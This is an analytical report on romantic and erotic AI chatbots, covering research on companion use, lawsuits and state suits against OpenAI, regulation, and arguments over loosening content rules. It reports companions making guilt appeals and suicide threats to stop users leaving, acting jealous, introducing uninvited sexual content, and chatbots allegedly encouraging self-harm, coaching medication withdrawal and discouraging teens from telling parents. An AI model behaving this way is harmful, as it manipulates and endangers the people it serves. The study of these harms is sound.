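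Surveys show that romantic use of chatbots is common among young adults. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 and found that 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. Research described in the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* links such use to less stable relationships and poorer communication, and most of these users had not fully told their partners about it. PsyPost's *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* covers a survey that found a similar link to poorer mental health. None of these surveys can show whether chatbot use damaged relationships or people in unhappy relationships turned to chatbots.

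### How companions hold on to people

Developers lose engagement when users end a conversation, which gives them a reason to discourage leaving. In *Emotional manipulation by AI companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues documented companions that acted disappointed and made manipulative emotional appeals when users tried to leave. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), Shen, Huang and colleagues reported that when people tried to delete their Character.AI accounts, a pop-up warned them that they would lose "the love that we shared".

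Chen and Hiniker studied such behaviour over whole relationships by interviewing 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romance with an AI at 18 to 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The AI companions asked for reassurance, ended nearly every reply with a question and started quarrels. One woman's AI boyfriend blocked her whenever they argued. She used up her free messages trying to win him back, and then had to pay for more.

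The worst case involved a character on Character.AI that another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book. The character criticised a woman's dress, called her an idiot and threatened to kill himself when she tried to leave. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat frightened her so much that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

Companions sometimes brought up sex when users did not want it. One participant's companion turned every subject to sex, even when she asked a factual question, and told her that sexuality was part of his nature. Eom and colleagues heard similar complaints in their November 2025 interviews with 20 users. One user who worked through emotions with a companion on the app Nomi tried for weeks to stop it from bringing up a fetish, then deleted the companion. Another had lasting nightmares after a companion introduced sexual violence without warning.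 An adult who passes an age check and chooses a companion has therefore not necessarily agreed to everything it may say.

Both research groups recruited largely through online communities, which attract unusually committed users. Their interviews are good evidence that these things happen, but not of how often they happen.

Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots. Among the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the user's thoughts and 32% described conflict with work, school or other duties. Because the researchers searched for accounts of addiction, these percentages don't apply to ordinary users. Only 23 of the 334 entries concerned sexual use, which people may be reluctant to discuss even under a pseudonym.

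The largest collection of first-hand accounts from minors is in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026). It uses 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model judged likely to come from teenagers. The posts described comfort, a chance to explore identity and practice for difficult conversations. They also described dependence, trouble at school and AI characters that drifted into romance or sex against the user's wishes. Knowing that the companion was artificial didn't prevent guilt or grief, so reminding teenagers that they are talking to an AI may protect them less than developers hope.

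### What users gain

The same studies contain many accounts of benefit. An autistic trans man told Chen and Hiniker that his companion on the app Kindroid was worth $40 because it helped his mental health. Shen and colleagues were looking for addiction in the posts they collected, but one user credited a chatbot with helping them work through trauma and seek medical care.

Lai and Cheon (2026), in *Fast-food Intimacy*, interviewed 16 users of an AI boyfriend on the Chinese social app Soul, most of whose users are young women. The interviewees used it for its constant availability and for freedom from social judgement. Both can make a chatbot easier to rely on, but they are also hard to find elsewhere, especially for people whose families or friends disapprove of their love lives.

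Sexual expression is itself a benefit. One woman told Eom and colleagues that critics were uncomfortable with neurodivergent women expressing their sexuality on their own terms. She deleted her first post about her companion within two hours because of harassment, and she also received threats of rape and death. A private chatbot may well be safer for someone like her than a public forum or a date with a stranger.

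Therapists are also trying out simulated romance as a treatment. *Therapists test an AI dating simulator* (Petrova, 2026) reports that men with chronic romantic isolation who completed a three-month guided dating simulation reported less loneliness and sexual distress. The guidance may account for much of the improvement. The simulation was also meant as practice for dating people, whereas a subscription product earns more if users keep using it.

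*Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used three language models to sort 5,504 posts from Reddit communities for AI companions. About 14% were mainly about storytelling and role-play. In posts about the writer's own companion, positive emotion was more common than negative (33% against 18%). People who enjoy their companions are more likely to stay in such communities, so these figures probably overstate how positive users in general feel.

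Creative and compulsive use can be hard to separate. The largest group in the addiction study, 125 of the 334 entries, was people absorbed in fictional worlds they had built with a chatbot. Most of those who replaced the chatbot with a hobby or with writing stories on their own found this helped. Their need for fiction was evidently not the problem, so a developer might help them more by adding natural stopping points than by banning a genre.

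### Harm from tightening the rules

Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023, after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, is the clearest demonstration that tightening content rules can hurt people. Fabes reports that users wrote on Reddit that they had lost a partner, and that moderators of the Replika forum posted suicide-prevention resources. One user wrote that it was "hurting like hell". The company's chief executive later acknowledged that the companions' personalities had been lost along with the feature, and within weeks the company began to restore it.

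The episode gives companies a reason not to ban erotic companions, since a ban can harm adults who have come to rely on them, and a reason not to sell them in the first place, since users become so attached. Once a developer has allowed such relationships, it can no longer correct a mistake without hurting some of the people it wants to protect. OpenAI shelved adult mode before launch, so no users lost a partner. If it ever launches the feature, it would be wise to plan beforehand how to withdraw it, including giving users notice and a way to keep their conversations.

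Changes unrelated to sex can cause similar distress. One person interviewed by Eom and colleagues compared a change of model to having a companion "ripped out of my arms". In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) analysed 3,383 Reddit posts about AI romance from 2017 to 2025 and found that discussion had shifted from intimacy to technical problems, platform rules and consequences in real life.

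Safety filters can also harm the people they are meant to protect. OpenAI routes some sensitive conversations to models that it considers safer. One subscriber told Eom and colleagues that when this happened, the tone changed abruptly and a blue badge appeared. The subscriber felt "stigmatized just for having a feeling" and filed a disability-rights complaint against OpenAI. Another interviewee said that filters interrupted harmless conversations about women's sexual health. A third preferred Gemini's fixed disclaimers, which give a warning without changing how the assistant talks.

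A person in crisis who feels punished for speaking openly may stop doing so, or move to a chatbot with no safeguards. But an abrupt change of model may prevent a worse conversation, and 20 interviews cannot show which happens more often. The interviewees wanted some restrictions but not a ban. Two supported age limits, though one objected to how OpenAI planned to check ages. A third, who worked with teenagers, doubted that age checks would protect them.

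### What carries over to a general assistant

None of these studies gave people erotica in a general assistant and measured how it affected them.

| Evidence | Product | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, Phang and colleagues, OpenAI's estimates | ChatGPT | Not measured as a separate factor |
| Chen and Hiniker, Eom and colleagues | Companion apps and general assistants | Wanted by some users, uninvited for others |
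| Shen and colleagues | Companion apps and general assistants | 23 of 334 entries, a few of them about ChatGPT or GPT-4 |
| Fabes | Mainly companion apps | 8% of the 970 posts about users' own relationships |
| Replika's change of 2023 | Companion app | Removal of erotic role-play |

The closest evidence on erotica in a general assistant is a few Reddit posts. One user said he spent a lot of time learning to get around ChatGPT's restrictions because its sexual stories gave him "God like powers" over a simulated world. Another wrote explicit stories with GPT-4 and called generative AI "really addicting". Both posts come from a collection of complaints about addiction, so they can't show how erotica in an assistant would affect a typical adult.

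People probably become attached to general assistants in the same ways as to companion apps, because these patterns have already appeared in general assistants. Six of the 16 people in Chen and Hiniker's study had their relationship with a general assistant, including three with ChatGPT. One man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when life got better. Another man's companion became flirtatious before he had begun a romance with it. Some of these users had set up romantic scenes themselves, so the model may have been responding to that, but they formed these relationships without a companion app or a character designed by the developer.

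Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) dispute the common picture of a lonely user who deliberately turns to a companion chatbot for emotional support. If much of that support instead comes from ordinary use, a general assistant will reach vulnerable people who would never have installed a companion app.

The rates of harm found on companion apps do not apply as well to general AI assistants, because companion apps attract people who already want a relationship. The findings apply better to people who would switch on an adult mode than to other users, and better still to users of Grok's companions, which are much the same kind of product.

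Of the ways to loosen content rules, providing erotic text on request has the least direct evidence of harm to consenting adults. The case against flirtatious personas is stronger, because the complaints about jealousy, coaxing and uninvited sexual content all involve a character that acts like a partner. The four-week trial found no harm from a warmer voice at low levels of use, but OpenAI's clinicians found that an older, more agreeable model handled emotional reliance worse than a newer one.

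Small effects on a minority of users would be hard to see in figures for ChatGPT as a whole. Suppose that 5% of its 800 million weekly users had switched on adult mode, and that heightened attachment among them had risen from 0.15% to 1%. That would have affected another 340,000 people, but the share among all users would have risen only from 0.15% to about 0.19%. A change in how OpenAI detects attachment could easily produce a difference of that size. The company would have had to track adult-mode users separately to notice the harm.

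## Lawsuits and laws that change the calculation

A harm too small to show up in a company's usage figures can still cost it a great deal in court. Adult mode would have brought OpenAI about $192 million a year if one user in a thousand had subscribed for it. The company had to weigh that against the legal cost of launching it:

expected cost = chance that a claim succeeds × size of the award + cost of compliance

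This calculation should include only the costs that loosening the rules adds, because OpenAI faces lawsuits whether or not it sells erotica. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compliance costs $40 million a year and a lost case costs $1.5 billion. If adult mode raises the yearly chance of losing a case by 5 percentage points, its expected cost is $115 million and it is still profitable. If it raises the chance by 15 points, the expected cost is $265 million and it loses money. The break-even point is about 10 points. Nobody can estimate this chance very precisely, so two careful companies could make different decisions about the same feature.

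An award can also grow with the number of users. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June 2026, seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court found 100,000 violations and imposed the maximum for each, OpenAI would owe $1 billion.

### Claims about words and claims about design

Suppose a man harms himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot. If his family sues over what it told him, they have to show that particular replies helped cause the harm. The company can answer that he was already ill, that he broke its rules, or that the replies were protected speech.

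A design claim concerns choices the company made for all its users, such as a flattering tone or a memory that is on by default. A consumer-protection claim can also cover what the company told the public. Consumer-protection laws bar a company from selling a dangerous product and then lying about it, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A case may therefore depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about ChatGPT. A state can use advertisements and internal documents as evidence, and usually doesn't have to prove that any one reply injured anyone.

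A state has little basis for suing a company over an explicit story that an adult requested, provided the company was open about what it was selling. The state has a stronger case if the company gave its assistant a jealous persona, or promised that children couldn't get in when they could.

Deception claims are easiest to bring against companies that promise a lot. SpaceXSI warns in its terms that "sexual situations" may arise, while OpenAI advertises ChatGPT to parents as safe for teenagers. A state could therefore find it easier to prove deception by OpenAI, even if Grok is the riskier product. This difference matters less for claims of defective design or public nuisance, which don't depend on a broken promise.

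### What eight states allege against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All are Republicans except Arizona's. According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), the suits target both ChatGPT's design, which allegedly endangered children and other vulnerable people, and OpenAI's marketing, which presented it as safe.

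The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that users would trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). None of these allegations has been tested at trial.

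All eight states rely on consumer-protection law and claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community's health or safety. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Arkansas and Montana accuse the company of unlawfully collecting data from minors. Nebraska also cites its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

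The states want civil penalties, damages, the deletion of data and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values. That demand comes from the suits' other subject, OpenAI agents that hacked into outside systems, and is unrelated to companions or erotica.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules for the whole industry. It also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. The average is little help in assessing the states' main concern, because it would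 still be under 15 minutes if 98 teenagers used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and two used it for four hours.

A better argument for OpenAI is that all the incidents in the suits may predate August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. The states answer that it is far from clear that the new version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media's tests support the states on some points, including the missing alerts to parents. But even a safer product would mainly help OpenAI resist an order to change ChatGPT, since it wouldn't make past advertising true.

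### Florida's and British Columbia's suits

Florida had sued on June 1, the first state to do so. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) treats engagement as a commercial strategy. It alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and turned on by default, drew users "further and further into engagement" by simulating a personal connection. It also claims that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT, although OpenAI sets the minimum age at 13.

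Florida is also suing Sam Altman personally, alleging that he chose which features went into production. If that claim succeeds, executives who overrule their safety staff to launch a popular feature could be risking their own money. A penalty that shareholders would barely notice could still influence the decision to launch.

In September the state asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order would keep minors off ChatGPT and bar OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. Florida also wants to stop ChatGPT from offering more information after it has answered a question, and from using human-like pronouns or the language of a trusted friend, according to *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) in the conservative outlet The Blaze. OpenAI had already cut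 back its teasers in March, but this order would go much further and apply to adults too. No ruling on the request is publicly known.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. That case concerns violence, as do several of the private ones, and sexual content and companionship play no evident part in it. It still adds to the legal costs that investors see.

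### The families' cases

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI denies responsibility and blames any harm on his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

The Raines rely partly on strict product liability, under which the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains their argument that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) covers their suit, along with others.

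In October 2026 the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, brought a similar case. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports their allegations that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into conversations that convinced him life was suffering, and that OpenAI designed it to maximise engagement. The allegation that ChatGPT raised the subject makes it harder for OpenAI to blame misuse.

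The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication and that this led to her death. They cite the company's Model Spec as evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers point out that users cannot override the Spec's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but that its guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to build the necessary guardrail and chose not to. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued.

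The same argument could apply to any rule that a company loosens. If OpenAI let users override its erotica rule and someone then came to harm, lawyers could present the old version as proof that a stricter rule was feasible. A company that publishes detailed rules is more exposed to this argument than one that keeps them private, so this kind of liability could discourage companies from publishing their rules for outsiders to check.

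The rulings so far are procedural. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge let a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, continue alongside a related state case. By July the California proceedings included about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

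OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that it isn't liable when criminals use factual information from the chatbot, according to Field (2026) in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that the plaintiffs amended their claims and that OpenAI asked the court on November 25 to dismiss those too. If the court agrees that ChatGPT is not a product, many other plaintiffs will be less likely to win, though the ruling will matter less for states that sue over deceptive advertising.

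The closest precedent for a flirtatious persona is Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become romantically attached to one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and several others on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the character's design had caused the boy's death.

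### What Meta's cases suggest about the size of an award

Reports on the state suits mention two very different sums from Meta's child-safety cases, $942 million and $18 billion. They come from separate cases.

New Mexico took Meta to trial under its Unfair Practices Act, arguing that the company had told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they weren't. In March 2026 a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties. A judge ordered another $567 million in relief in August, which brought the total to $942 million, according to Newsroom America.

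The $18 billion is the most Meta may have to pay under a settlement, also reached in August, that resolved claims by nearly every other state and ended a trial over addictive design. New Mexico and Florida rejected the settlement, as Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports, so the $942 million isn't part of it.

New Mexico's award comes to roughly $450 for each of its about 2.1 million residents. The settlement comes to at most about $57 for each of the roughly 315 million people outside New Mexico and Florida. The eight states suing OpenAI have about 24 million people. They would receive about $1.4 billion at the settlement's rate per resident, or about $11 billion at New Mexico's.

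These figures are only a rough guide to OpenAI's risk, because the states have to prove their own facts and a chatbot used for homework differs from a social network that teenagers scroll through for hours. But even $1.4 billion is about seven times the $192 million a year that adult mode might have earned. If erotica had added even a modest part of that risk, it would have wiped out a good share of the profit.

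Meta also agreed to strengthen its child-safety measures, then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A company that has to bear the cost of such measures has good reason to want its rivals to bear it too. An industry-wide rule would also ease the pressure to loosen content restrictions, because no developer could gain by being more permissive than the rest.

### Laws on companions, age checks and intimate images

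Lawsuits punish a company after the event, while the laws below impose duties in advance.

| Law | Date | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force January 1, 2026 | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI where users could be misled, and operators must have a protocol for suicidal users. Known minors get break reminders every three hours and protection from sexual images |
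| US Senate, GUARD Act | Introduced October 2025 | As introduced: age checks for chatbot users, no AI companions for minors, repeated reminders that the chatbot is not human |
| US, Take It Down Act | Removal duty from May 19, 2026 | Platforms must remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request |
| Australia, online safety codes | March 9, 2026 for AI companions | Age checks before chatbots provide sexually explicit material |
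| UK, Online Safety Act | July 25, 2025 for age checks | "Highly effective" age checks for online pornography |
| EU, amended AI Act | December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| China, rules on human-like AI services | In force July 15, 2026 | The December 2025 draft proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent for minors to use emotional companions, and human intervention in a suicidal crisis |

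SB 243 probably covers general assistants as well as companion apps, because it defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. Its restrictions for minors apply to sexual images and statements that directly tell a minor to engage in sexual conduct. OpenAI's own rules for teenagers are stricter and exclude all romantic role-play.

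California's duties towards minors apply when the operator knows that a user is under 18. A company that predicts users' ages may therefore take on legal duties that it could avoid by not checking. Australia avoids this perverse incentive by requiring age checks.

Britain's Online Safety Act leaves a different gap. As Parliament passed it in 2023, the Act exempts text-only content from its duty on companies that publish their own pornography. OpenAI limited adult mode to text, so the feature might have fallen outside that duty, though other parts of the Act could still have applied. The EU ban covers Grok's edits to photographs of women, but not stories about fictional lovers.

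Outside China, where pornography is already illegal, none of the laws in the table prohibits an assistant from writing erotica about fictional adults for an adult reader. SB 243 also does not prohibit a companion chatbot from acting jealous towards an adult.

Congress had not passed national rules for chatbots when the eight states sued. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) had already predicted that states would adapt Kentucky's complaint to their own laws. The Trump administration prefers a single, light national standard, which could greatly reduce the companies' expected costs if it overrode state claims. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws.

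### OpenAI's measures of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, a month after the states sued, OpenAI announced new measures against child sexual abuse material. A user who asks ChatGPT for such material now sees a warning that directs them to specialised help, and OpenAI suspends their account for 24 hours (The Indian Express, 2026). The company already blocked these requests and permanently banned repeat offenders.

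OpenAI also released a classifier for abuse images, developed with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Selected organisations get access first. In early tests, it flagged 48% fewer images than an older tool but found the same number of abusive ones. If the older tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find all 200. The share of correct flags would rise from 20% to 38%, so reviewers would spend far less time on false flags.

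The lawsuits may have sped up these steps, but OpenAI has not said so, and such tools take longer than a month to build. The measures also don't change its rules on adult content, since no version of adult mode would have allowed abuse material. The classifier examines images, so it wouldn't solve the problem OpenAI's engineers had separating legal from illegal erotic text.

### The free-speech objection

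In 1988 two people picked and ate poisonous mushrooms that an encyclopedia had described as edible. Both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that they could not hold the publisher liable, because the threat of lawsuits would deter people from sharing ideas. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, uses the case to argue that broad liability would make developers restrict useful answers as well as dangerous ones. The First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, limits when courts may award civil damages for speech.

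The earlier filter example shows why this fear is reasonable. Loosening the filter let through 150 more harmful answers but helped 1,520 more people with harmless requests. Someone whom ChatGPT wrongly refuses a love scene is unlikely to sue, but a harmful answer can lead to a lawsuit. If each harmful answer carries an expected legal cost of $1,000 and each wrongful refusal loses the company $20 in business, loosening costs $150,000 and brings in only $30,400. The company will then keep the strict filter, even if the answers are worth much more than $20 to the people it refuses.

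The state suits mainly target OpenAI's own advertising and design. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims, and a court can punish a false promise of safety without deciding which stories a model may write. FIRE itself accepts that a chatbot's functions may not all have the same protection. The judge in Garcia's case declined at that early stage to treat the character's output as protected speech. Capriel (2026) reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* that a widow suing over the Florida State University shooting also argues that free speech doesn't protect the company.

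That answer works less well for some of the remedies. Florida asks the court to stop the company from calling ChatGPT safe, which would restrict advertising, but also to stop ChatGPT from speaking like a friend, which would restrict what adults can read and hear. A narrower order could let adults choose a warm persona but forbid the company from designing it to discourage them from leaving.

Age checks have firmer legal support. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages, accepting the burden on adults in order to protect children.

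### Whether the law has discouraged loosening

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned OpenAI, Meta, xAI and nine other companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children, according to Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). Seven weeks later, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman announced erotica for "verified adults". OpenAI planned to exclude children from the product rather than give it up.

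OpenAI later shelved the plan in March 2026, probably in part because of the private suits, which it had listed among its main risks for investors. The state suits can't explain the decision, because Florida did not sue until June. xAI kept its companions and restricted their explicit conversations only where a regulator pressed it to.

So far, the law has mostly led companies to limit looser rules on erotic text to users who pass an age check. It may do more to discourage flattering models and possessive personas, because the states' claims about agreeable design cover adults as well as children, and an age check is no defence against them. Whether it does will depend on the courts, which have yet to rule.

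The age check also creates liability. OpenAI's system at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. If the company sold erotica as adults-only while knowing of such an error rate, a state could accuse it of the same kind of deception that cost Meta $375 million in penalties in New Mexico. Publishing the error rate would weaken that accusation, but it would also show parents what share of minors get through.

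## Whether loosening fits respect for adults and the developers' stated safety aims

Outside China, none of the laws described above stops an assistant from writing erotica for an adult. Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to allow it, and several have said publicly what they want their products to do for people.

### What the developers say they aim at

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI says it owes its "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, using a term from trust law, where a trustee must put the beneficiary's interests before his own. It also expects to need substantial resources, and promises to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise its aim of benefiting everyone.

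In 2016 and 2017, OpenAI's filings still described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to Fortune (2026). Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had also dropped the word "safely" from its mission in a tax form released in November 2025. He told Fortune that it would be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when neither of their missions mentions it.

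OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) gives the most specific account of what ChatGPT is for. OpenAI wrote that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because people come back to something useful. But that measure also counts people who come back because they can't stop. A man who opens ChatGPT every evening to learn Spanish is counted the same as a man who opens it every evening to talk to a character he has fallen in love with.

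On a podcast that same month, Altman named a "sexbot avatar" as something OpenAI had declined to build, although it would have helped growth.

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue. In its example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should tell him that the free plan may be enough for his coding hints and emails. OpenAI later described this rule as a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit, "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The company decides which time is beneficial, and this is hard to judge for erotic role-play because much of its purpose is to pass the time.

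OpenAI's guidance on emotional reliance offers some help in judging when using erotica is a problem. The company expects future models to respond to such reliance by encouraging contact with other people, Search Engine Journal reported. By its definition, an hour of erotica is not a problem in itself, but it becomes one if it replaces dinner with a friend every night.

A month after OpenAI shelved adult mode, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, promised users "very broad latitude". He also wrote that OpenAI should minimise local harms as well as catastrophic ones, err on the side of caution when uncertain, and relax constraints as evidence comes in. The hold on adult mode fits that rule, but the October 2025 announcement did not, because Altman promised erotica and OpenAI left the study of its long-term effects until after launch. The Decoder points out that under another of his principles,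 adaptability, OpenAI reserves the right to change course.

xAI's stated mission was to understand the universe, which neither calls for a flirtatious character nor rules one out. Anthropic has been stricter about sex. Its usage policy of September 2025 barred sexually explicit content, including erotic chats. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model should not optimise for engagement or reliance, and that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

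### Four arguments for loosening

People who defend looser rules rarely set out their reasoning in full. The table reconstructs it.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Adults may choose legal content whose risks fall mainly on themselves. Erotica about fictional adults is such content | Developers should let adults have it |
| Substitution | People refused by a careful assistant will use a careless one. They are safer with the careful one | The careful developer reduces harm by allowing erotica |
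| Funding | Building beneficial AI takes a great deal of money. Looser rules bring in money | Looser rules serve the mission |
| Separateness | Developers' safety aims concern catastrophes. Erotic text can't cause one | Allowing it doesn't conflict with those aims |

### Adults and legal content

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, not for his own good. A woman who privately reads an explicit story about fictional characters harms nobody else. If an assistant refuses to write it, she loses something, and people with few other sources lose more. A gay man in a small religious town may have no bookshop that stocks what he wants to read, and may have good reason not to be seen buying it. Some OpenAI employees had this kind of history in mind when they questioned the ban.

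Mill was writing about compulsion by the state and by public opinion. A company that declines to write a sex scene compels nobody, just as a bookshop compels nobody by choosing its stock. OpenAI has made this defence harder to use by comparing its product to infrastructure, because people accept less moral selection from a telephone company than from a bookshop. It expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, and says that it therefore limits intellectual freedom only where it believes a rule is necessary.

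OpenAI is also more permissive about other legal products that do harm. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one, and OpenAI marks it as a violation if the reply first raises the ethics of the business. It seems odd to help someone sell cigarettes but leave the sex out of a love scene. The best explanation is that OpenAI would be supplying the erotica itself, whereas the tobacco user still has to make and sell the cigarettes.

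Critics reply that adults can be vulnerable too. A widower who talks to a chatbot until four in the morning would pass any age check. Some adults are also vulnerable to alcohol and gambling, but societies rely on age limits because the alternative is to assess every customer's state of mind. Users would resent such an assessment from a chatbot, and one user whom OpenAI moved to a safer model already felt stigmatised. But bars and casinos do more than check age. Bar staff shouldn't serve someone who is already drunk, and many casinos let gamblers ban themselves. An assistant could let users set a limit in advance, or break off a scene when someone shows signs of crisis, without asking every adult to prove that they are well.

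A chatbot also differs from a novel, which is the same for every reader and has an ending. A chatbot writes for one person, may remember what they liked, and can always write more. Eom and colleagues argue that companion apps sell continuity, because users have to keep paying to keep the relationship. Their interviewees recognised the risks and carried on, so warning users and letting them choose may protect them less than it seems to. The company can also change the companion overnight, and users have to live with the result.

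Respect for adults is a good argument for allowing erotica on request but a poor one for Ani, a character instructed to be jealous. Mill held that nobody may sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justified letting him choose. A subscription is far from slavery, but his reasoning applies in a weaker form. An explicit story leaves its reader about as free to stop as he was before, while Ani's jealousy discourages a user each time he tries to leave.

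### Where refused users go

Customers still want content that an assistant refuses to provide. After Replika stopped working with OpenAI, it continued to offer erotic role-play until 2023. A defender of adult mode could say that a lonely adult is better off with ChatGPT, which OpenAI trains not to encourage exclusive relationships, than with a character that acts jealous.

Whether this reduces harm overall depends on who comes. Suppose that a careful assistant harms a share *c* of its erotic users and a careless one harms a larger share *r*. If *m* people move from the careless product to the careful one, and *n* people take up erotic chat who would otherwise have gone without, total harm falls only when

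*m* × (*r* − *c*) > *n* × *c*

or, rearranged, when *r*/*c* is greater than 1 + *n*/*m*. If one person takes it up for each person who moves, the careful assistant has to be more than twice as safe. With nine newcomers for each, it has to be more than ten times as safe.

ChatGPT's size makes this condition hard to meet. Suppose 5% of its 800 million weekly users, or 40 million people, had switched on adult mode. If a tenth of Grok's 117 million monthly users had moved to it, they would have made up 11.7 million of that group, and the other 28.3 million would have been newcomers, leaving aside users of other apps. ChatGPT would then have had to be about 3.4 times as safe as Grok to keep total harm from rising. It may well be, given Grok's record, but nobody has measured either rate of harm. The calculation also leaves out the newcomers' pleasure, which matters if adults may judge what is good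 for them.

Every developer except the most careless can name a worse rival. If each loosens its rules for that reason, rules become looser across the market, and the users who moved are no safer than before. Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, thinks the company is caught in such a race. In an essay for The New York Times, syndicated as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he recalls that when he interviewed there in 2020, the company warned in its Charter of a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. In 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek made headlines, Altman called the new competitor invigorating and said that OpenAI would bring forward some releases.

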